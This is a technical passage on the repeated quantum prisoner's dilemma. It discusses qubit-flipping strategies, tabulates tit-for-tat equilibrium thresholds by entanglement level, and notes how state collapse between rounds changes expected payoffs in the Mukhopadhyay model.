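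The change comes from the meaning of D, not from quantum mechanics. Playing D flips a qubit already flipped in the previous round, so playing it every round produces D, C, D, C and so on. Two players who do this alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. A player who flips once and then leaves the qubit alone produces D every round. That strategy is a strict equilibrium against tit-for-tat for every δ, just as in the classical game. Ordinary pennies that nobody resets would behave the same way, and the entanglement level does not appear in either threshold.

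Entanglement does matter if tit-for-tat starts with Q instead of C. The conditions of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then give these thresholds with the usual payoffs:

| Entanglement level s | Tit-for-tat starting with Q is strict when | D every round is strict when |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | δ > 2/3 | δ < 1/2 |
| 0.1 | δ > 3/5 | δ < 1/3 |
| 0.2 | δ > 1/2 | never |
| 0.3 | δ > 1/3 | never |
| above 0.4 | always | never |

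As δ approaches zero, only the first round counts, and the thresholds become 1/5 and 2/5, as in the game with moves C, D and Q. When the players are more patient, tit-for-tat can resist the D player at lower levels of entanglement.

The comparison leaves out the move iσy, which earns 5 against an opening Q. An impatient player who could use that move would do so, so when δ is small, tit-for-tat starting with Q is not an equilibrium of the full game at any level of entanglement.

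When players use Q repeatedly, the results also depend on whether measurement collapses the state between rounds. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the state as collapsing to one of the four cells after each round, but their formula applies successive moves without collapse. For a player who always uses Q against one who always uses D, the formula returns the qubits to CC in every second round. If the state collapses after the first round, the second round gives CC with probability (1 − s)² + s² and DD otherwise. At s = 0.3, each player's expected payoff in that round is 2.16 instead of 3.
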